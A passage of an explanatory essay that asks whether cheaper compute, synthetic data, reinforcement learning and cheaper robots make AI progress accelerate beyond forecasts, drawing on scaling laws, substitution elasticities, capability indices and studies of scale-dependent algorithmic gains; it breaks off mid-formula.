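# Do cheaper compute, synthetic data, reinforcement learning and cheaper robots speed up AI progress beyond forecasts?

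## The claim and the four inputs

The usual list of inputs to progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is computing power, data and algorithms. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) traces their growth from the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network trained with around 700,000 arithmetic operations, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, trained with an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵). A more specific list now has four entries: chips deliver more computation per dollar, models help make the data that later models learn from, reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, and robot hardware is getting cheaper.

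Some people argue that these improvements reinforce one another, meaning that more of one raises the benefit of adding more of another. They also argue that this effect is strong enough to make progress speed up, and that forecasters have left it out, so AI advances faster than they predict.

The inputs can reinforce each other without accelerating progress. Better simulators may make every extra chip more useful to a robot developer, but progress will not accelerate if the returns to chips and simulators diminish quickly enough. Whether it accelerates depends largely on how easily one input can replace another. Progress can also accelerate without exceeding a forecast that already assumed the acceleration. If progress does exceed a forecast, that does not prove the inputs reinforced each other, since investors may have spent more on chips than the forecaster assumed.

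Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for a strong version of the claim, in which AI improves software, then chip designs, then chip production. It roughly estimates the chance that progress accelerates at about 50% with software alone and about 90% with all three, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gives the main objection: if innovations mostly help at larger scales of computation, then computation becomes a bottleneck, an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of the others achieves little. The essay describes this argument as suggestive and the evidence for it as shaky. In Forethought's account, robots are the workforce that builds chip factories, while in the four-input claim they also supply experience for training AI.

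### What the inputs are

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010 for the most notable models, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that it has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

Much of this computation goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict missing pieces of a very large collection of text or images, typically the next fragment of a word. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it has not yet been trained by attempting problems and having its answers scored.

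People wrote most of the text on the web, and developers can use it faster than people write it. Henshall reported that Epoch researchers predicted developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. Synthetic data offers a way around the shortage because it comes from a model or simulator rather than from people or the world. For example, a model might write a thousand variants of a geometry problem with solutions, and a checking program would discard those with wrong solutions. The Epoch essay describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic data, tailored to the tasks developers want models to do well.

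In online reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then tries again. "Online" means that the attempts come from the current model rather than a fixed archive. The scorer can be a person, another model or a simple test, such as whether a computer program runs correctly. Generating the attempts and updating the model both use compute.

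Robot hardware is the input that lets AI act in the physical world. A robot needs a robot policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. For example, given camera images, joint angles and the words "put the parcel on the belt", the policy produces motor commands. There is no archive of robot movements comparable to the web's archive of text, so developers have to get training data from people steering robots, from simulators or from the robots' own attempts.

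A hypothetical warehouse robot could use all four inputs. A developer wants a robot arm to lift parcels out of a bin and onto a conveyor belt, and starts with a base model that can already tell a padded envelope from a cardboard box. A simulator generates millions of artificial bins with different lighting, weights and friction. The policy practises on them by reinforcement learning, earning a point whenever a parcel lands on the belt. With more compute, the developer can simulate more bins. The arm then keeps learning in the real warehouse, where its failures reveal errors in the simulator. For example, shrink-wrap might be more slippery than the developer had assumed. The developer then corrects the friction and runs the simulation again.

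If arms become cheaper, the warehouse can install more of them and find the errors sooner. Each correction makes the next hour of simulation more useful, so cheap robots make compute more valuable, which is the kind of reinforcement the claim describes. A bottleneck is just as possible. If a worker has to refill the bin after every failed attempt, extra arms and chips will achieve little until somebody automates the refilling.

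### Cheaper compute and more compute

The supply of compute can grow because a dollar buys more of it or because buyers spend more. Epoch AI estimates that the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Total AI computing capacity grew much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which its *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 as a doubling every seven months.

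The quantity of compute equals spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. If capacity grows 3.3-fold while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must have grown by a factor of 3.3 / 1.49, or about 2.2. Measured in logarithms, which add when factors multiply, cheaper compute accounts for ln 1.49 / ln 3.3, or about a third, of the growth, and higher spending accounts for the other two thirds. Across the confidence interval for price, the share from cheaper compute ranges from about a quarter to two fifths.

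That comparison is slightly imprecise because it sets the price of new chips against a stock that includes old ones. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures allow a more precise one. They total about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in 2025 dollars. With these totals, the growth in new computing power divides as follows.

| Chips bought | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power | Share of growth due to price |
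|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 against 2023 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× | 15% |
| 2025 against 2024 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× | 57% |
| 2025 against 2023 | 5.0× | 2.35× | 11.8× | 35% |

Over the two years, better value for money again accounts for about a third of the growth in compute, but its share differs sharply between the years. In 2024 buyers got more compute almost entirely by spending more. In 2025 most of the spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and better value for money contributed more than half of the growth. Price improvement seems to arrive in jumps with each chip generation, so two or three years of data are a poor basis for estimating a steady rate.

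Epoch AI bases these figures on the peak performance listed on each chip's specification sheet, and real workloads can fall well short of it. It also prices Google's and Amazon's in-house chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. The figures can also understate growth in useful capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, because that work depends on more than peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists memory and communication between chips as the other factors in its new index.

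The division between price and spending matters because spending has a limit. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Henshall in 2023 that companies would keep increasing spending until extra compute improved performance only slightly, after which compute would grow only as fast as its price fell. At the recent rate of price decline, compute would then double every 1.7 years instead of every seven months. Epoch has since said that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and it expects that building compute still faster would require dramatic economic changes.

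Growth in new computing capacity has slowed from its peak. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. So if AI progress has sped up since 2024, the cause would have to be better use of the chips or a larger share of them going to the leading models, rather than faster growth in the world's supply.

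### Two measures of progress

To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score that combines its results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI drew on 41 of them in mid-2026. The statistical model behind the index estimates the ability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using the cases where several models have taken the same tests. In simplified form,

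expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model gains more from doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. The numbers themselves are arbitrary: Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this by comparing the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The objection is serious for any claim of acceleration, because the same models can form a straight line on one scale and a curve that steepens on another. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In November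 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own office tasks, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee.

The time horizon measures an AI agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, timed by how long they take skilled people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. OpenAI's model o3 had a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes, so it would complete about half of the tasks that take an expert 110 minutes. The horizon does not measure how long o3 itself works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because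 the agent must succeed more often.

A time horizon is easier to understand than an ECI point, though the estimates are coarse. METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models that complete nearly all the test tasks. When the ECI first appeared, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index would appear as exponential growth in METR's time horizons.

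The ECI ranks models by benchmark scores, and METR's horizon rests mostly on software tasks. Neither would show whether robots had improved, so that evidence has to come from robots themselves. METR warns that horizons differ between kinds of work by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

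### What "beyond forecasts" requires

Whether progress is beyond forecasts depends on which forecast it is compared with, including when and how that forecast was made. Suppose three people at the start of 2024 had predicted how much quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, would grow over the next two years. The first extended the sixfold growth of 2023 and predicted a factor of 36. The second assumed flat spending and a 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, and predicted a factor of 2.2. The third correctly guessed that growth would settle at 2.5-fold a year, and predicted a factor of about 6. Actual growth was far below the first forecast, nearly three times the second and in line with the third.

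In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a shortage of data would interrupt the growth of AI models at "maybe" 10%. Whether or not an interruption followed, that single outcome could not have shown his estimate to be wrong. Judging forecasts stated as probabilities requires many of them, with outcomes that everyone can check.

A forecast's method also determines whether it could have left out the way the inputs reinforce each other. A forecast that projects compute, data and robots separately and then combines the gains may leave out the interaction term, the part of the joint gain that appears only when the inputs improve together. A forecast that extends the past trend in overall capability already includes any reinforcement that was present while that trend formed. Reinforcement would push progress beyond this second kind of forecast only if it had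 grown stronger since then.

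## When improving several inputs at once makes progress accelerate

Economists use the word "complementary" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, inputs reinforce each other, so improving them all at once brings an extra gain. In the second, one input cannot easily replace another, so the slowest to improve limits how much the others help.

Two inputs often make each other more valuable even when a shortage of one limits output. A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van until it hires an eleventh driver. Each new driver makes the vans more valuable, so a shortage of drivers limits what the firm can get from its vans. In *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*, Stern (2008) classified ten elasticities that economists have used to measure these relationships. He noted that when production has only two inputs, they normally raise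 each other's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit. So even if better data makes chips more valuable, data may still be a bottleneck.

Progress accelerates, in the sense used here, when output multiplies by a larger factor each year than it did the year before. A quantity that doubles every year adds more and more in absolute terms, but its growth rate is constant. That rate depends on how fast each input grows and on its elasticity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. Over a short period,

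growth of output = (elasticity of input 1 × growth of input 1) + (elasticity of input 2 × growth of input 2).

Growth can therefore speed up only if some input grows faster or some elasticity rises.

### Three ways to combine two inputs

Suppose that each year training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, reaches 12 times its starting level after one year, 144 times after two and 1,728 times after three. The inputs reinforce each other, since after two years an extra chip does nine times as much useful work as it would have done with the original algorithms. But multiplying the inputs does not by itself make growth accelerate. Effective compute still grows 12-fold each year, because a 1% increase in either input always raises it by 1%.

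Even here, the size of the interaction term depends on the scale. In the first year, compute alone would add 3 to the starting value of 1, and efficiency alone would add 2. Together they add 11, which is 6 more than the sum of the separate gains. In orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compute adds 0.60 and efficiency adds 0.48, and their joint gain of 1.08 equals the sum. An interaction term produces acceleration of the kind discussed here only if it remains after taking logarithms.

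The following formula has such a term. Let x and y be the orders of magnitude by which two inputs have grown, and let

log₁₀(output) = x + y + 0.2xy.

Output would behave this way if, for example, better algorithms helped more at larger scale. If both inputs grow by half an order of magnitude a year, output grows by 1.05 orders of magnitude in the first year, 1.15 in the second and 1.25 in the third, or factors of about 11, 14 and 18. The elasticity of output with respect to x is 1 + 0.2y, so it rises as y grows. If y stopped growing, output would return to steady growth.

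A forecaster who extended the first year's growth would predict 3.15 orders of magnitude after three years. The actual figure is 3.45, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of two. A forecaster who tested each input alone and added the results would predict 3.0, which is too low by a factor of nearly three.

Now suppose that output needs both training compute T and data D, and that neither can easily replace the other:

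output = 2 / (1/T + 1/D).

Compute and data both start at 1. Compute grows fourfold a year, but data grows only 1.5-fold. Output grows by a factor of 2.18 in the first year, 1.81 in the second and 1.63 in the third, and the factor approaches data's 1.5. Growth slows because output comes to depend mostly on data, the slower-growing input. At the start, a one percent rise in either input raises output by half a percent. After three years, a one percent rise in compute raises output by only 0.05%, while the same rise in data raises it by 0.95%.

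Compute and data still raise each other's marginal product in this formula, but compute is so far ahead that more of it adds almost nothing to output. If compute grew 40-fold instead of fourfold in the fourth year, output would grow by a factor of 1.58 instead of 1.55. If compute still grew fourfold but data grew by a factor of 3 instead of 1.5, output would grow by a factor of 3.04. If data began growing fourfold every year, output would immediately do the same. Someone who watched only output would see progress accelerate sharply and then settle at the new rate.

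### How easily one input replaces another

The compute-and-data formula belongs to a family known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

output = (a·T^ρ + (1 − a)·D^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here a is the weight on compute, between zero and one, and ρ determines how easily the inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). Equal weights and ρ = −1 give the formula above, with σ = 0.5. As σ approaches zero, output approaches the smaller input. At σ = 1 the inputs multiply, as compute and efficiency did in the first example, though with exponents that sum to one. When σ is infinite, output is their weighted average, and enough of one can make up for any shortage of the other.

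The table lists the factor by which output grows. In every case, compute grows fourfold and data 1.5-fold a year, from equal starting points and with equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 4.00 |
| Unlimited | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.69 | 4.00 |

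When inputs grow at steady but unequal rates, output accelerates only if the elasticity of substitution between them exceeds one. Production then relies increasingly on the faster-growing input, but output never grows faster than that input, so the acceleration fades. Inputs that need each other most produce a slowdown, although calling them "complementary" suggests nearly the opposite.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example from AI research with the same form as the compute-and-data formula. Training requires two processes, the total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If each process initially uses half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55% of its original level. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5%. They expect AI's help with only one process to cause "growth spurts" that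 stall unless AI also starts to improve the other.

An estimate for the wider economy shows both senses of complementarity. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, fitted a function of this family to US data and put the elasticity of substitution between AI hardware and a combination of skilled labour and equipment at about 0.89. They then simulated two permanent changes. Doubling the weight of AI in production lowered output by about 1.9%, because the economy relied more on a scarce input. Halving the price of AI hardware raised output by about 1%. Those effects sum to a loss of about 0.9%, but making both changes together left output almost unchanged. The interaction therefore added nearly a percentage point to output, though output was still lower than with the price cut alone.

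### Model size and data

The best-measured pair of AI inputs is the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training text ran from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They summarised the results in a scaling law for the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

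L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the number of tokens whenever they double the number of parameters. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used the same amount of compute to train four times as many parameters on 300 billion tokens.

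The conclusion held up better than the published coefficients. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed about 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had added further error. The corrected law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

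It implies that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original coefficients implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the main results also hold even with sizable errors in the parameter counts.

We can use the corrected law to calculate what happens when developers scale only one input. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the second and fourth rows below use about the same amount of compute.

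| Change from Chinchilla's size and data | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 100× parameters | 100× | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| Unlimited parameters | Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |
| 10× parameters and 10× tokens | 100× | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

If the amount of data stays fixed, enlarging the model cannot reduce the loss below a floor set by the data penalty. Increasing both model size and data tenfold gives a lower predicted loss than training an infinitely large model on only the original 1.4 trillion tokens. The exact losses are unreliable because these sizes are far outside the range of the experiments and the standard error on E alone is 0.03. But the comparison between rows does not depend on E.

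In this law, size and data are hard to replace but do not reinforce each other at all. Ten times as many parameters would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.045 however much data it had. More recent experiments contradict that. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the law needed an interaction term. Working with 404 runs from that project, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated directly how the benefit of extra data changes with model size. It changed throughout the range, and mostly in the direction of reinforcement. They proposed raising the two penalties to a joint power:

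L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

The new form is the same as the law of Hoffmann and colleagues when k = 1, and the inputs reinforce each other when k is below one. On a separate set of runs that Videau and colleagues trained, the new form cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the 404 older runs, it cut that error only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues fitted the same form to their own models in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) and estimated k at about 0.41. It reduced the error on a model left out of the fit by about two thirds.

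So larger models do seem to gain more from extra data. Ajroldi and colleagues' smallest model, with 48 million parameters, soon stopped improving much on test tasks as they gave it more tokens, while the larger ones kept getting better. But this interaction does not make progress accelerate. When they calculated the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, the part above E fell by about 18% for every tenfold increase in compute. That percentage already includes the interaction and stays the same at every scale, and loss still cannot fall below E.

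Detecting an interaction between inputs requires training runs that vary them separately. If model size and data always grow in proportion, very different coefficients can fit the results about equally well. In one set of fits on Wikipedia text, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a coefficient A of 4.26 million under one choice of training runs and 239 under another. For the same reason, it is hard to measure from the historical record how much chips, synthetic data and reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects, because all of them improved during the same few years.

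### The measure of output

Whether inputs reinforce each other can depend entirely on how we measure the result. If we measure a model's quality by 1/(L − E), so that a higher number is better, the law of Hoffmann and colleagues takes the form of the compute-and-data formula, in which each input raises the other's marginal product. The interaction changes from zero to positive even though the models and the runs are the same.

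Stern recounts that in 1934 the economists John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to abandon the first sense of complementarity in the theory of consumption, because it required measuring how much satisfaction goods provide. Economists can observe only which bundle of goods a consumer prefers. The dispute over whether the ECI scale is linear raises the same problem for AI.

The difficulty of replacing one input with another can be measured by how many extra tokens would make up for a smaller model. That number is the same whether one plots the loss, its inverse or its logarithm. The corrected exponents give an elasticity of substitution between parameters and tokens of about 0.74, well below one, which means that the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

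How much progress appears to accelerate can depend on the measure. Suppose there are seven generations of models, and underlying ability rises by exactly one unit from each generation to the next. Their benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve used in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their time horizon doubles with each generation. The last column shows the share of ten-step jobs a model finishes if its benchmark score is its chance of getting each step right and one mistake ruins the job.

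| Generation | Ability | Benchmark score | Time horizon | Ten-step jobs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 1 minute | 0% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 2 minutes | 0% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 4 minutes | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 8 minutes | 0.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 16 minutes | 4% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 32 minutes | 28% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 64 minutes | 62% |

Ability grows steadily by assumption. The benchmark gains get larger up to the fourth generation and then shrink. The time horizon grows at a constant percentage rate, although its curve would steepen on a chart marked in minutes. An employer who needs whole jobs done would see almost no improvement for four generations, then a sudden large one. People using these different measures could all describe the same models accurately and still disagree about whether progress had accelerated.

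Economic value can also lag behind AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI progress might accelerate on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, without a matching acceleration on work that is harder to check.

### What can make growth speed up

Once the measure is fixed, output growth can accelerate in four main ways. One is an interaction term that remains after taking logarithms and outweighs the diminishing returns to each input. The inputs must also keep growing fast enough. In the example with the 0.2xy term, suppose growth in both inputs slowed in the third year from 0.5 orders of magnitude to 0.4, or from about 3.2-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Output would then gain 0.99 orders of magnitude instead of 1.25, less than in either earlier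 year.

An input can also start growing faster. If yearly compute growth rose from fourfold to fivefold while efficiency still tripled, their product would grow 15-fold a year instead of 12-fold, even if the two inputs didn't interact. The product's growth rate would rise once, and would keep rising only if compute growth kept rising.

Removing a bottleneck has a similar effect but can produce a much bigger jump, as when data began to keep pace with compute in the earlier example. Synthetic data might remove the bottleneck for a developer who is short of text, if it is a good enough replacement. The size of the jump depends on how far the other inputs had outgrown the scarce one, and growth levels off again once another input becomes scarce.

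The remaining possibility is feedback, in which output makes the inputs grow faster. Better models can write better training data or earn revenue that pays for more chips. Feedback can keep raising the growth rate without further outside stimulus, but only if each round adds more than diminishing returns take away.

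## How algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute

Compute and algorithms interact if a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a large training run by a bigger factor than for a small one. Researchers can test this by comparing old and new designs trained with different amounts of compute. A few groups have done so, with models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Measuring a compute-equivalent gain

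A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. To measure it, a researcher trains a model with the old method, notes the loss, and finds how much compute the new method needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needed 10¹⁸ operations and the new one needs 5 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 2.

That comparison holds for only one amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) operations to match the old one trained with C. On a log-log chart of loss against compute, the two methods' lines are parallel if f is constant and have different slopes if f changes with C, in which case the innovation is scale-dependent.

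Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−α) with the old method and as C^(−β) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β).

A small difference in slope has a large effect over a wide range of compute. With slopes of α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the gain grows 1.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, and therefore tenfold over a 100,000-fold increase.

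### Small changes that overlap

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) produced that estimate by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of published language models.

To find the innovations behind that number, Gundlach's team took a small Transformer, the design that today's language models use, with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. A newer optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, gave 1.67×. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44× and a newer activation function 1.17×, while the choice of learning-rate schedule changed the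 result by less than 5%.

These gains did not multiply. Reverting four components at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 expected from the separate measurements. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token after another, but multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. The difference between these two figures, the interaction term, is −0.44 orders of magnitude.

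Their explanation is that the parts of a modern design suit one another, so an old part hurts performance more there than in the design it came from. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7× for the four components together, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and lowers the Transformer's total advantage to 5.9×.

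Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team took rough values from other studies. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, might add a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76×, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000× to be explained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

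The missing factor could come from innovations that help more at larger scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

The removable loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers, so ten times as much compute cut it by 14% for an LSTM and by 19% for a Transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a removable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew 3.7-fold between those two losses. By the fitted curve, a Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to go from 3.4 to 2.5.

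The four newer components made little difference to the slope. The Transformer had an exponent of 0.093 with them and 0.089 without them, which the team considers practically the same. If this difference is real, the advantage from the components would grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.7 over five orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the effect of switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

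The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Chinchilla's recipe grows both at the same rate. The two recipes perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's does increasingly worse than Chinchilla's at larger scales. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from switching to Chinchilla's recipe using the published scaling law and did not test it experimentally.

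### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, to compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate. The total gain over an LSTM breaks down as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
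| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, and over eleven years it averages about 2.1-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years, would deliver in a decade.

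Some sources cite larger totals because an earlier version of the study extended the curves to 2025. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses that version, which gives an efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the same innovations would have raised efficiency only 155×, a doubling about every 13 months.

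### One steeper curve and a stream of them

Switching to a design with a steeper scaling curve raises the rate of progress once. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the removable loss would fall by about 9% a year with LSTMs and about 12% a year with Transformers. A developer who switched from LSTMs to Transformers would get an immediate improvement, because the Transformer already performs better, followed by faster progress at a new steady rate. The elasticity of the removable loss with respect to compute would rise from 0.067 to 0.093 and stay there.

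Progress will keep accelerating only if the curve keeps getting steeper, which requires a stream of new designs that each steepen it. Gundlach and colleagues found one clear example of such a design in a decade. The switch to Chinchilla's recipe was a one-time fix for a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training data.

The gain from mixture of experts may also depend on compute. Gundlach's team counted it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which it grows with compute. One puts the gain at 7× for 10²² operations and the other at 20× for 10²⁰, so they disagree on how fast it grows. If either is right, scale-dependent innovations account for more than 88% of the total.

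Efficiency can also appear to grow exponentially without any new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues describe a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute every year. Its compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A rising gain over an old baseline is therefore weak evidence that algorithms are still improving.

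Even a steeper curve eventually stops mattering on a measure with a ceiling, such as a benchmark score. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that two developers' results on any such measure converge in the long run, even if their compute grows at different exponential rates.

### How far the result can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues think the usual model, in which capability is algorithmic quality times compute, has been conclusively shown to be wrong. The Epoch AI essay is more cautious and warns against relying on one study. The difference in slope is well supported within the range of the experiments, where the fitted curves match the results closely, but its effect at commercial scale is much less certain.

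The largest LSTMs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate at 10²² operations assumes that the curves hold for another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves at the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Even 10²² operations is modest, since GPT-4 used about 1,600 times as much in the same year.

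The 3.7× gain from Chinchilla's recipe depends on the scaling law's original coefficients. With the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at the same compute budget is about 2.4×, which lowers the total to roughly 2,200× but leaves the share from scale-dependent changes at 88%. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's recipe before they adopted Chinchilla's.

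LSTMs might also scale better than they did in these experiments. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach's team acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

The study left out post-training, including reinforcement learning, and did not test better data, which could account for much of the remaining gap. According to the Epoch AI essay, models also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations cannot explain this improvement, because their gains grow only when compute does.

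The historical record may also overstate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. Developers with growing budgets had more reason to look for methods that work well in large runs than to improve small models. If compute had stayed constant, they would have looked for other kinds of methods and might have found some that are still unknown. Forethought's figure of 155× does not account for this, because Forethought assumed the same inventions at a fixed scale.

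Compute may make innovations easier to find as well as more useful. An innovation worth 3× at today's scale might be worth 100× at a larger one, and Forethought argues that researchers would then notice it even if they implemented it badly. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

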